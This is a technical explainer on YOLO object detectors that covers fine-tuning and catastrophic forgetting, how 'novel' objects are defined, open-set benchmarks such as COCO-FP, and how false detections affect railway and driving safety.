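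Fine-tuning can change how high the class scores typically are, so a threshold that suited the COCO model may not suit the new one. The developer chooses it on the validation images. Suppose these show 500 workers and give the following results:

| Threshold | Workers found | Workers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 430 | 70 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 470 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 490 | 10 | 90 |

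At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector misses three times as many workers as at 0.10. Whether the 70 extra false alarms at 0.10 are acceptable depends on how the machine responds to them. A track machine at walking pace can slow down for each one, but a train that brakes hard from high speed may injure its passengers. The table covers only the kinds of objects in the validation images. The detector will report more novel objects as workers at 0.10 than at 0.25, but if the images contain few such objects, the count of false alarms will barely reflect this.

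### Forgetting the old classes

A neural network trained only on new data can quickly lose what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in networks that learned sets of arithmetic facts one after the other. Ultralytics' *Catastrophic Forgetting* explains that the new training changes the same weights that stored the old skill, and the new loss does not reward keeping that skill.

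In the railway example, the company removed the outputs for the old classes, so the fine-tuned model loses those classes even without forgetting. Cows, a known class for the downloaded model, are therefore novel objects for the fine-tuned one.

Forgetting in the strict sense appears when a developer keeps the old classes on the list, adds new ones, and trains only on images labelled for the new ones. De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto (2025), in *Teach YOLO to Remember*, measured it on YOLOv8n. They trained the detector on 40 of the COCO classes for 100 epochs, then on the other 40 for another 100, and tested it on all 80. These are the mAP scores for plain fine-tuning and several remedies:

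| Second stage of training | First 40 classes | Second 40 classes | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.0 | 27.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard distillation | 26.9 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Distillation adapted to YOLO | 23.8 | 25.5 | 24.6 |
| Adapted distillation with replay | 29.4 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

A model that trained on all 80 classes together scored 37.3.

After plain fine-tuning, the network could no longer detect any of the first 40 classes, although it still had an output for each. Many second-stage images contained unlabeled objects of those classes. Training treated these objects as background and so lowered the scores that the first stage had raised.

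Adding a single new class can cause most of this loss in accuracy. In another test, De Monte and colleagues trained a detector on 19 of the 20 Pascal VOC classes and then on the last one. After plain fine-tuning, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on the 19 old classes was 14.0, compared with 74.4 after adapted distillation and replay. The latter is close to the 78.5 that joint training reached over all 20 classes.

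#### Distillation and replay

Distillation uses a frozen copy of the old model as a "teacher". Both models run on each new image, and the loss includes a penalty when the outputs of the model being trained differ from the teacher's. A dog in the new images may have no label, which pushes the trained model's "dog" score towards zero. The teacher still gives the dog a high score, so the penalty counteracts that push.

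The standard version of this method preserved performance on the old classes but scored 11.0 on the new ones. De Monte and colleagues attribute the low score to the box outputs. The teacher predicts a box at all 8,400 locations, nearly all of them on background, where training never corrected the coordinates. Training the new model to copy those coordinates makes it reproduce noise and limits its ability to learn.

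Their version weights each box by the teacher's highest class score at that location, so background boxes have little effect. It also compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for each edge distance instead of the raw numbers behind them. In a test with 10 old and 10 new Pascal VOC classes, this second change alone raised accuracy from 57.3 to 71.8. This comparison relies on the distance probabilities of distribution focal loss, which YOLO26 no longer has, so the method would need to be adapted again for that model.

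Replay keeps a small store of images from the earlier training and mixes them into the new set. De Monte and colleagues stored 6,000 COCO images, about 5% of the total, chosen to represent the classes as evenly as possible. The stored images' labels covered only some of the classes, so they discarded those labels and used the teacher's output instead. Replay mattered more over a longer sequence of training stages. After the second 40 classes were added in four groups of 10, plain fine-tuning scored 2.9 over all 80 classes, adapted distillation scored 15.7, and distillation with replay scored 23.5.

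Even the best result in the table is 10 points below joint training. The model was small and started from an ImageNet-trained backbone rather than a full COCO detector. Small machines also have little memory for stored images. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) examines three ways of choosing which images to store for a nano-sized YOLO11 on indoor drones, where a larger vision-language model supplies the labels.

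#### Does freezing prevent forgetting?

In Gandhi and Gandhi's fruit experiment, COCO accuracy stayed at 36.7 mAP at all three freezing depths, which appears to contradict these results. However, Gandhi and Gandhi kept the old 80-class output beside the new one for fruit, whereas ordinary fine-tuning discards it. When everything before the head is frozen, the old output receives the same features as before, so its results cannot change. An identical score is much harder to explain when the neck is retrained, unless the old output still used an unaltered copy of the neck. The experiment therefore supports keeping the old output on unaltered layers, but it does not show that ordinary fine-tuning preserves the old classes.

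Freezing some layers also does not protect the trainable ones from forgetting. In *How to add another class to YOLO26n-pose without catastrophic forgetting*, a user of the Ultralytics forum describes adding a class to a model that detects people and their poses. The user froze the first 22 layers and labelled the people in the new images, but the model still either missed people or predicted the stiff poses of the training images. This is one person's report, but it is consistent with forgetting in the head, which was free to change and had only the new, narrower set of people to learn from.

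According to Ultralytics, the only reliable way to prevent forgetting is to include images of the original classes in the new training set. This requires a lot of labelling, because every object of every listed class needs a label in every image. To add "excavator" to the COCO list, the railway company would have to label all the cars, dogs and benches in its own pictures, and any excavators in COCO's 118,000 images. A trained model can generate many of these labels, but any mistakes it makes then become part of the training data.

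### What a small or uniform dataset teaches

The images in a fine-tuning set usually come from a few places over a few weeks. The detector can learn to rely on anything that all the labelled objects have in common, even if it isn't part of the objects themselves.

Suppose every worker in the railway company's images wears an orange vest, and nothing else in them is orange. A toy model of the "worker" score uses two features from 0 to 1, a human outline and an orange patch:

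score = sigmoid(−6 + a × outline + b × orange)

Every labelled worker has both features at 1, and the background has neither. Any pair of weights that adds up to 9 then gives each worker a score of 0.95, so the training loss cannot tell one pair from another. On other objects they behave very differently:

| Object | Outline | Orange | Score if a = 8, b = 1 | Score if a = 3, b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
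| Worker in a vest | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Person in a dark coat | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Orange traffic cone | 0.2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.65 |

The second detector misses a trespasser in a dark coat and reports a traffic cone as a worker. If the validation images come from the same sites, both detectors have the same mAP on them.

The surroundings can have a similar effect, because the class score at a location also depends on the area around it. If every worker in the training images stands on ballast, the crushed stone under the rails, ballast may add to the score. Ballast alone cannot produce a high score, because the images also show many areas of empty ballast, where the target is zero. But a worker on a concrete platform or in snow lacks the contribution from ballast and may score below the threshold.

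Pretrained weights offer some protection against a detector learning to recognize people by their orange uniforms, because COCO shows people in all kinds of clothes and places, and freezing layers preserves the filters learned from those images. Training on images from more sites helps more, especially if they break the accidental link between orange and people by including people out of uniform and orange objects that are not people.

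A scene-based split exposes some of these shortcuts, but only if the validation sites differ from the training sites in the relevant feature. If every site on the railway uses orange vests, splitting by site will not reveal whether the detector relies on them.

Validation provides even less information about novel objects, and a shorter class list makes this worse. Missing a cow lowered the downloaded model's mAP on COCO, but it doesn't lower the fine-tuned model's mAP, because cow is no longer one of the classes. A validation set assembled to show workers and excavators may well contain no cows, so a model could reach an mAP of 95 on it regardless of how it responds to cows.

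### What the railway detector can no longer name

The fine-tuned detector has gained "excavator" and kept a narrower version of "person". It has lost the other 79 COCO classes, including many that can turn up on or beside a railway:

- bicycles, cars, motorcycles, buses and trucks, for example at a level crossing;
- trains, including a wagon standing on the same track;
- dogs, horses, sheep and cows;
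- suitcases, backpacks, umbrellas, chairs and benches on or near the rails;
- traffic lights and stop signs.

If the annotators boxed only people in work clothes, anyone else, such as a passenger, trespasser or child, becomes a novel object that closely resembles a known class. Objects that COCO never covered, such as deer, fallen trees and rocks, remain novel after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned detector labels any object on this list "worker" or "excavator", or does not detect it at all. It may well label a yellow truck "excavator", because many excavators have similar colour, wheels and cabs. But if the training images showed unlabelled trucks parked beside the track, training will have lowered the "excavator" score for them, and the detector may miss a truck that is stuck on the crossing. The downloaded model would have had a good chance of labelling that truck correctly.

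### The case for a narrow class list

Despite these losses, there are strong reasons for narrow fine-tuning. The general model has no output for an excavator or a runway bolt, so a detector that has to name them needs some retraining. Fine-tuning also adapts the network to the camera's height, lens and typical distance from objects. Ultralytics staff tell users that limiting the list to relevant classes can improve performance by simplifying the task, but they give no figures.

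A short list of classes saves little computing time by itself, because most of the computation happens in the backbone and neck. Switching to a smaller model saves more, if that model is good enough for two classes. On the CPU in the earlier speed table, YOLO26n takes less than a fifth as long as YOLO26m.

Testing may benefit most from limiting the detector to a few classes. Suppose the company wants 100 test images of each class for every combination of four lighting conditions, three kinds of weather and three distances. Two classes require 7,200 images, which a determined team can collect, while eighty classes would require 288,000. The company can therefore gather much stronger evidence of how well the narrow detector finds workers and excavators than it could for a general model across all eighty classes.

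That evidence doesn't cover cows or stranded trucks, so the company has to cover them in some other way. The simplest is to run the unmodified COCO model alongside the fine-tuned one. Two passes of YOLO26n take about 78 milliseconds on the same processor, and the second model restores all 80 COCO classes without retraining. It also adds false alarms, and neither model has a class for fallen trees.

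## What counts as a novel object

An object is novel if it belongs to none of the classes on a particular detector's list, so the railway company's fine-tuning made cows novel. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) uses "unknown" and "out-of-distribution" in this sense. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists horses, tractors and boat trailers as anomalies relative to the classes of Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, although horses would be a known class for a COCO detector.

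A list of class names still leaves some cases open. Pascal VOC has a class "bird", yet *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) counts penguins among the novel objects found in images meant to show known classes. The penguins presumably come from Pascal VOC, since the paper's other dataset, BDD100K, consists of driving scenes. An annotator could just as well have labelled them birds. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty with cars, vans and rickshaws. The labelling instructions have to settle such cases, for example by specifying whether to box a van as a car.

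### Known classes in unfamiliar conditions

A pedestrian in fog may look unlike any pedestrian in the training images, but is still a person. The usual term for such a change is "covariate shift", which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines as follows, where x is the image and y its correct label:

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x)

In one kind of shift between training and test data, the images change but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Under "semantic shift", the test objects belong to classes missing from the training labels.

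These definitions come from image classification, where each image has one label. A night-time street photograph can contain both a familiar pedestrian in unfamiliar light and a deer, so for a detector the definitions have to apply to each object separately. Treating whole images as "novel" has also left cars and people in test sets that were supposed to contain neither.

Researchers disagree about what "out-of-distribution" means. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies count all known classes in changed conditions as in-distribution, while others count them all as out-of-distribution. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) finds that most studies use the term to mean "outside the label set", but it also offers a broader definition that covers any input to which the model cannot, or should not, generalize. Fog thick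 enough to stop the detector from recognizing objects would qualify under the broader definition.

For a safety function, it is better to distinguish new classes from familiar classes in changed conditions, because the correct outputs differ. A pedestrian in fog should still be labeled "person", and a run-time check that rejects her as novel discards a correct detection. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that methods meant to recognize new classes relied heavily on changed conditions, and so could easily mistake familiar classes for novel ones. A car with such a check might reject ordinary pedestrians when it snows.

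### Rare specimens

Some members of a known class look unusual even in good light, but they are not novel objects. Wu and colleagues show birds from Pascal VOC with unusual shapes or colours, and report that run-time checks sometimes rated such known objects as more novel than most of the truly novel ones. Chan and colleagues likewise count a car as known even if its colour never appeared in the training images.

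*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 driving scenes with 5,937 labelled objects of two difficult kinds. Over 90% of the objects belong to novel classes, such as dogs and strollers. The rest are unusual examples of common classes, such as an odd-looking cyclist. A detector without a class for dogs cannot classify a dog correctly, but it should still detect the cyclist. Missing the cyclist is an ordinary detection error, which lowers recall in any test set that contains such cyclists.

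### Unlabelled and unseen objects

An object is novel to a detector if its class is not among those the detector was trained to recognise, even if the object appears in the training images. For example, traffic cones appear in COCO photographs but are novel to a COCO detector because COCO has no class for them. A person the annotator missed in the same photograph is not novel, because "person" is a COCO class.

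Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, separate "unlabelled" unknown objects, which appear in the training images without a box, from "unseen" ones, which do not appear there at all. The common practice of training on Pascal VOC and testing on the 60 COCO classes that VOC does not label mixes the two, because many VOC photographs show objects of those classes. Other definitions centre on one of the two cases. Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, call unannotated objects in training images "unknown" and use them for training. Wan, Xiang and Zhou (2024), in *YOLOOC*, allow novel classes only at test time because they consider it unrealistic to have them in the training set.

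Both kinds are novel under the definition used here, although training directly suppresses the scores only for the unlabelled ones.

A stricter definition would reserve "novel" for objects that appear nowhere in a detector's training data, including pretraining, but nobody can verify their absence. Many open-vocabulary detectors build on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, and no one can search those for every electric scooter or fallen tree. Ammar and colleagues warn that methods with such outside supervision can violate the assumption that the unknown objects are unknown to the detector, which makes comparisons with other methods unfair.

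Wan and colleagues tried to rule out this leakage. They trained YOLOv5 from random weights and kept only COCO images without labelled objects of the novel classes, which left 13,372 training images for the first 18 classes. The remaining images could still contain novel objects, because the selection depends on COCO's labels. For example, Wan and colleagues found a rhinoceros in a COCO image, although COCO has no label for rhinoceroses.

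A detector's class list is quick to check and bears directly on safety, because it determines what the detector can report, whatever the pretraining images showed. However, defining novelty by this list groups together objects with very different training histories. A benchmark that uses this definition should therefore state what the pretraining data contained, as far as is known.

### Images altered by an attacker

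An attacker can make the detector give a wrong answer by changing the pixels of an image or putting stickers on a stop sign. The altered sign is not a novel object, because it is still a stop sign, which is a known class. Wu and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate problem and propose adversarial training for them, in which the network trains on deliberately altered images. Proximal negatives address unfamiliar objects.

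The two problems can overlap in practice. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker can use novel objects to provoke confident false detections without altering any pixels or having access to the training data. For example, someone could make cars brake by standing an ordinary mannequin at the kerb.

### Near and far novel objects

Novel objects are called near if they resemble a known class in looks or meaning, and far otherwise. Montoya and colleagues sorted test images this way for detectors trained on Pascal VOC. The near group included foxes, bears and zebras because VOC has dogs, cats and horses. It also included laptops, which resemble televisions, and beds, which resemble couches. The researchers sorted the images by category and then checked them by hand, which left 2,082 near and 2,117 far images. For detectors trained on BDD100K, they made a "farther" group of 3,568 images, since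 everyday photographs have even less in common with that dataset's road scenes.

The class list determines both whether an object is novel and how close it is to the known classes. A zebra is novel but close to a known class for a detector trained on VOC, while COCO includes zebra as a class. An object can also look like a known class without being related to it in meaning. One of the detectors in Wu and colleagues' study reported a sculpture of a bear in clothes as a person, though the sculpture resembled a person only in outline.

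The boundary between near and far objects varies between studies. Wu and colleagues include background pictures with no recognizable object in their far set, so some detections there are false alarms on scenery. Results for "far" objects in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable. The distinction is still useful because Montoya and colleagues found that detectors more often labeled near objects as a known class and more often ignored far ones. That result is an average over several detectors, including YOLOv8.

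### What counts as an object

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, argue that "detect every unknown object" is not a well-defined task, because it is unclear whether things like a car's tyres count as objects. Ammar and colleagues add trees, buildings, body parts and clothes to the doubtful cases. Without a rule for deciding such cases, nobody can count the novel objects in an image or measure what share of them a detector found.

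Hosoya and colleagues propose limiting the task to a "super-class", so that an animal detector, for example, must report unfamiliar animals but may ignore everything else. For traffic signs, they grouped 400 kinds of sign that tend to appear in the same images and made the largest group, with 230 kinds, the known classes. This simulates using a detector in a region with different signs. Ammar and colleagues use several super-classes at once for road images, with 50 known and 113 unknown classes, and delete classes for parts such as clothing.

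Restricting novel objects to certain super-classes makes scoring possible, but it excludes some of the objects that matter most on a road. If the super-classes are vehicles, animals and signs, reporting a mattress on the motorway counts as a false detection.

Three similar terms describe what a detector has to do:

- In open-set detection, a detector has to find its known classes in images that also contain novel objects, without giving the novel ones a known name.
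- An open-world detector reports novel objects as "unknown" and can learn them as new classes once people have labelled them.
- An open-vocabulary detector, such as YOLOE-26, takes its classes at run time.

Hosoya and colleagues note that many authors now expect open-set detectors to report unknown objects too, so readers can't tell from a paper's title which task was tested. An open-vocabulary detector's class list is whatever the user typed, so a cow is novel if they didn't type "cow".

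### Hard cases

A loose horse is clearly a novel object for a car whose detector has classes only for pedestrians and common road vehicles. The label "pedestrian" would be wrong, although Wu and colleagues found that a YOLOv10 model trained on BDD100K often used it for horses. The car should slow down and leave room for an animal that may bolt. A horse with a rider is harder to label, because one annotator may box only the rider and another may draw a single box around both. A box around only the rider ends at the rider's boots, so a car that estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box will place the obstacle too far away.

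Li and colleagues give an overturned lorry and a runaway tyre as examples of novel objects, using the term broadly enough to include rare specimens of known classes. By the class list, only the tyre is novel, since most annotators would still label the lorry "truck". The tyre was part of a known object while it was on the lorry, but it has no class once it rolls down the road by itself. The car has to stop for the lorry, and brake or steer around the tyre if it can do so safely.

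An annotator who sees a single frame may not realize that a figure in a bear costume is a person. Dataset makers disagree even about plainer cases. Chan and colleagues, for example, criticize LostAndFound, a German road dataset, for treating children as anomalies but not other people. The car should give any upright, moving figure the same space as a pedestrian. If somebody carries a large sheet of plywood across the road, the person belongs to a known class and the sheet is novel. If the sheet hides everything but the person's shoes, annotators may reasonably disagree about whether to box the shoes or the estimated outline of the body. Even a perfect "pedestrian" box would leave out the ends of the sheet, so the car needs to keep clear of the full width of the sheet.

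A car on a trailer is a known object on top of a novel one. Annotators could box the car alone or treat the car and trailer as one vehicle. The label "car" is correct but may mislead, because this car cannot brake or steer, and the trailer may extend a metre behind the car's bumper. A following vehicle should measure its distance to the rearmost point of the car and trailer, and predict that both will move with the towing vehicle.

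Whether a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus counts as a person depends on the detector's purpose. A detector used to search a picture collection may well need to find photographs and drawings of people, in which case they are a known class in unfamiliar conditions. A car should treat the photograph as part of the bus and respond to the bus without braking for the picture. Deleting every "pedestrian" box inside a "bus" box would be dangerous, because a real pedestrian walking in front of the bus produces the same arrangement. Comparing several frames is safer, because the picture stays in the same place on the bus. If neither the bus nor the figure moves, the car should treat the figure as a real person.

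### Novelty and hazard

An object can be novel without being dangerous, and dangerous without being novel:

| Object in the lane | On the COCO list? | Hard braking needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Yes | Yes |
| Pigeon | Yes, as "bird" | Rarely |
| Concrete block | No | Yes |
| Drifting plastic bag | No | No |

Li and colleagues apply two separate criteria when they choose objects for CODA. An object must be novel or an unusual example of its kind, and it must also block, or be about to block, a path the vehicle could take. Their software removes lidar points at ground level, partly to discard tin cans and small branches. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses a similar definition, a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location".

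A detector that labels both a concrete block and a plastic bag "unknown" correctly identifies both as novel, but that label isn't enough to decide whether the car should brake. The decision also depends on the object's size, its height above the road and how it moves. Since ignoring the block and braking hard for the bag can both cause a crash, slowing gently may be the best response until the car has a clearer view.

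Chan and colleagues present two benchmarks, the second of which avoids the question of novelty. The first covers anomalies, meaning objects that fit no known class. The second covers obstacles, meaning anything on the road surface that a car cannot drive over, whether or not it has a class. A van and a rickshaw are both obstacles, so nobody has to decide whether they count as cars. The obstacle images also show stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, all with the same label, although hitting a tree stump is far worse than hitting a toy. The obstacle benchmark also ignores everything outside the road, including a deer at the roadside that is about to jump out.

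## Novel objects reported as known ones

A hallucinated detection needs only one class score above the confidence threshold. A novel object can produce such a score if it shares parts, texture, outline or surroundings with a known class. Its differences from that class lower the score only if the network learned during training to use them.

### How a camel becomes a horse

Suppose that a detector trained on COCO, which has no camel class, encounters a camel at the edge of a field. As in the earlier toy models, each logit is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, here with invented numbers:

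| Contribution to the logit | Horse | Cow | Dog | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Four long legs | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Short brown hair | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Long neck and muzzle | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grass and fence nearby | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hump | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Logit** | 2.2 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| **Class score** | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

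The sigmoid turns the horse logit of 2.2 into a score of 1/(1 + e^−2.2), or 0.90. A person would see from the hump that the animal is not a horse, but the hump contributes nothing to the logit. If the training images contained no camels, lowering the horse score in response to a hump never reduced the loss. The score of 0.90 roughly reflects how often this mix of features belonged to a labelled horse in those images.

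The surroundings contribute 1.2 to the logit. On bare tarmac the logit would be 1.0 and the score 0.73, still far above the default threshold of 0.25. That threshold corresponds to a logit of −1.1, so the logit for the camel in the field would have to fall by 3.3 before the detector stopped reporting a horse.

The four scores add up to 1.71. One animal cannot be both a horse and a cow, but because each class has a separate sigmoid, a high score for one does not lower the score for the other. The detector outputs "horse, 0.90", as it might for a real horse in plain view.

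Some other detectors use a softmax function, which makes the class scores add up to 1. In this example, it would give "horse" 84%, or 77% if the detector also had a background class with a logit of 0. Softmax lowers the score a little, but "horse" is still the highest-scoring class.

A weighted sum also has no upper limit. If the camel's long neck activates the neck feature twice as strongly as a horse's neck does, that contribution rises from 2.0 to 4.0 and the "horse" score rises from 0.90 to 0.985, even though the camel's neck is less like a horse's. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) discuss this problem as "open space risk", the risk that a classifier responds confidently to inputs far from anything in its training data. They consider this risk generally unbounded for detectors that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class.

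### The first open-set test

Dhamija and colleagues also proposed the first protocol for testing detectors on unknown objects. They trained detectors on the 20 Pascal VOC classes, which do not include elephants. Faster R-CNN, which uses a softmax with a background class, reported elephants as "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. RetinaNet, which scores each class with a separate sigmoid, as modern YOLO models do, reported "cow" with 0.77. These single examples are too few to rank the two designs, but they confirm that a softmax does not prevent the error.

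The third detector was YOLOv2, which still had an objectness score. Redmon and Farhadi had presented objectness as the probability that a box contained a known object. Dhamija and colleagues found that it was also high for many unknown objects and suggested reading it as "generic objectness". The network had evidently learned something about objects in general from the labelled boxes, even though the loss treated unlabelled objects as background. The detector could therefore give an unknown object, such as an elephant, a high objectness score and then label it as a known class.

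They also argue that it is unrealistic to expect a detector to reject every unfamiliar object. The number of possible object types is unlimited, so no training set can include examples of them all as background.

### Resemblance, context and shape

Wu and colleagues sorted the false detections of a YOLOv10 model trained on Pascal VOC by their likely cause. Some objects closely resembled a known class, such as a white tiger cub reported as a cat and a narrow bench reported as a chair. Others appeared in a typical setting for the class, such as a monkey on grass reported as a bird and an offshore drilling platform reported as a boat. A third group had misleading outlines, such as a plant whose shape resembled a bird's posture. All these errors remained after both fine-tuning against novel objects and run-time filtering, so they are examples of errors that are hard to eliminate.

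Wu and colleagues examined the role of context using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image where the network responds strongly. For each detection, they cropped the network's feature grids to the predicted box at all three resolutions, averaged the features at each position, and coloured the strongest responses red and orange.

The strong responses lay mainly on the object's body in correct detections, but on edges, corners and background textures in false "bird" detections. Many of these false birds appeared in green scenes full of trees, where the strongest responses were on the leaves. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to report a bird if it found either bird features or a typical bird background. The two usually occur together in training images, so this rule would rarely cause errors there. But it could cause the network to report a novel object among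 trees as a bird because of the background alone.

The maps make this explanation plausible but do not prove it. They show where features are strong, but the averaging, as described, ignores how much each feature contributes to the "bird" score, so strong responses on leaves could have no effect on that score or even lower it. Each grid position also reflects a wider area of the image, so a response on the leaves may come partly from the animal next to them. Finally, each map covers only the inside of the box, so it cannot show the influence of anything outside it.

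Changing the image would be a stronger test. If painting the leaves grey removes the false "bird" detection, and moving the monkey to a car park does too, the leaves mattered. If the score hardly changes, the explanation is wrong for that image, even if the leaves are bright red on the map. Repeating the test on a few hundred false detections would also show how common the problem is, which a selection of pictures cannot.

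### COCO-FP: a test made of look-alikes

In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a test set for false detections on objects outside the COCO list. They began by analyzing three detectors of increasing accuracy, including YOLOv9. Most kinds of error became less common as accuracy rose, but false detections on background remained frequent.

They took their pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories in which most images show one main object, and selected them in four steps:

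1. They removed categories that overlap with COCO, such as bananas, kinds of bird, and compasses, which annotators might confuse with clocks. About 600 categories remained.
2. They ran Co-DETR, a highly accurate detector that is not a YOLO, on 50 random images per category and dropped the categories that produced few or no boxes.
3. They ran it on all remaining images and kept those with a box scoring above 0.3. They then checked every image by hand and removed any that contained a COCO object or several objects.
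4. They kept at most the 100 highest-scoring images per category. If Co-DETR mistook several categories for the same class, they kept the worst. Koalas, sea lions and dugongs all became "bears", for example, so only the dugongs stayed.

COCO-FP adds 3,772 images in 50 categories to the 5,000 validation images of COCO. The added images contain no COCO objects, so any detection on them is a false positive.

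A false detection lowers mAP only if it scores higher than at least one correct detection of the same class. Suppose a detector labels 60 real bears and 40 dugongs as bears, all with scores above 0.8. The dugongs reduce its precision at that threshold from 100% to 60%. If the dugongs scored lower than every real bear detected, the average precision for bears would not change.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 released models with fixed class lists, 13 of them YOLO models, without retraining any. All 26 lost accuracy. These are the mAP figures for most of the YOLO models and four others:

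| Model | COCO | COCO-FP | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-S | 37.4 | 35.4 | 2.0 | 5% |
| YOLOv5-X | 50.7 | 47.7 | 3.0 | 6% |
| YOLOv7-X | 52.9 | 49.0 | 3.9 | 7% |
| YOLOX-S | 40.5 | 37.2 | 3.3 | 8% |
| YOLOX-X | 50.9 | 45.4 | 5.5 | 11% |
| YOLOv8-S | 44.9 | 40.9 | 4.0 | 9% |
| YOLOv8-X | 54.0 | 49.2 | 4.8 | 9% |
| YOLOv9-S | 46.8 | 41.9 | 4.9 | 10% |
| YOLOv9-E | 55.6 | 50.2 | 5.4 | 10% |
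| YOLOv10-S | 46.2 | 42.0 | 4.2 | 9% |
| YOLOv10-X | 54.4 | 49.4 | 5.0 | 9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 43.2 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 5% |
| DINO | 58.4 | 56.3 | 2.1 | 4% |
| RT-DETR | 54.3 | 48.6 | 5.7 | 10% |
| Co-DETR | 64.1 | 60.3 | 3.8 | 6% |

The mAP loss of about five points is an average over 80 classes, but the added images cover only 50 categories. If YOLOv9-E mistook each category for just one class, at most 50 classes were affected, and they lost at least 8.6 points on average.

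The small and large versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 lost about the same share of their accuracy, so using a larger model did not reduce the loss. YOLOv5 lost a smaller share than any later YOLO in the table. Liu and colleagues observe that detectors with box templates, such as YOLOv5, tend to lose less than those without. YOLOv5 also has an objectness score, which YOLOv8 dropped, but this alone doesn't explain the difference, because YOLOX has one too and lost as much as the newer versions. The models also differ in their training, so the difference can't be attributed to any single cause from this table.

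Liu and colleagues added only images that had already fooled one detector, Co-DETR, so the test exaggerates how often such errors occur. It is better evidence that detectors share the same weaknesses, since YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 each lost a larger share of their accuracy than Co-DETR did.

#### Fine-tuning on COCO

Liu and colleagues also tested open-vocabulary detectors. For two of them, the comparison includes the same model before and after fine-tuning on COCO:

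| Model | COCO | COCO-FP | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-X, before | 46.8 | 43.0 | 3.8 |
| YOLO-World-X, after | 54.7 | 49.8 | 4.9 |
| GLIP-L, before | 51.3 | 47.7 | 3.6 |
| GLIP-L, after | 59.4 | 53.4 | 6.0 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on both test sets but widened the gap between them. The models improved more at detecting objects in the 80 classes than at ignoring other objects.

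An open-vocabulary detector can be given the names of novel objects, such as "dugong", to reduce the chance that it labels a dugong as a bear. Liu and colleagues added all 50 category names of the troublesome objects, but this hardly helped YOLO-World-X. The extra names raised its score on COCO-FP from 43.0 to 43.5 before fine-tuning, but lowered it from 49.8 to 49.6 afterwards. Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, lost accuracy on ordinary COCO images when given the extra names, although Liu and colleagues warn that this may be an anomaly in how it handles them.

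### How often YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 do this

COCO-FP gives no error rate per object. For YOLOv8, such a rate follows from figures that Montoya and colleagues published in 2025. They give the share of labelled novel objects that the detector still reported as a known class after a run-time filter, and the share that the filter correctly marked as unknown. Adding the two gives the approximate share that would have received a known class's name without the filter:

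| Training data | Novel objects | Reported as a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Near | 34–47% |
| Pascal VOC | Far | 16–26% |
| BDD100K | Everyday photographs | 5–6% |

The ranges cover two image sources and four filters. A detection counted only if its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object, so a "dog" box around only a fox's head would not count.

The low rate for BDD100K, the driving dataset, is little reassurance because it is an average over many kinds of object, most of which look nothing like road users. The rate is far higher for some kinds. Wu and colleagues report that a YOLOv10 model trained on BDD100K made over 1,000 "pedestrian" detections in about 1,000 pictures of horses.

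In the same study from late 2025, the BDD100K model's false detections on near novel objects had an average score of 0.46 at a threshold of 0.25. Scores reached 0.78 in one picture of sheep. Neither study tested YOLO11 or YOLO26. Both models keep separate sigmoid scores for each class, so the mechanism still applies, but the rates may have changed.

### What a wrong name can cause

In the earlier example, a car brakes for a plastic bag labelled as a person. Suppose a lorry is following 25 metres behind, with both vehicles travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 39 metres. The lorry driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so the lorry needs 87.5 metres to stop. It has only 64 metres (the 25-metre gap plus the car's 39 metres), so it hits the car.

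If the false detection lasts only half a second, the car slows to 21 metres per second and the lorry driver has a good chance of adjusting. Engineers can therefore require a detection to persist over several frames before the car brakes hard. This helps prevent hard braking for brief errors, but it delays braking for real people. It doesn't help when a mannequin looks like a person in every frame.

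A wrong label can also cause a wrong prediction of where an object will go. A planner that uses a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second for pedestrians will predict that a horse labelled "pedestrian" will move 3 metres in two seconds, but a bolting horse can cover 24 metres in that time. A planner can also predict movement for an object that stays still, so a car may wait at a crossing because a statue labelled "pedestrian" is predicted to step into the road.

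In other uses, the main problem is false alarms. Liu and colleagues give the example of a fire suppression system that discharges its extinguishers when a camera detector reports a fire. People also learn to ignore real alarms when false ones are frequent.

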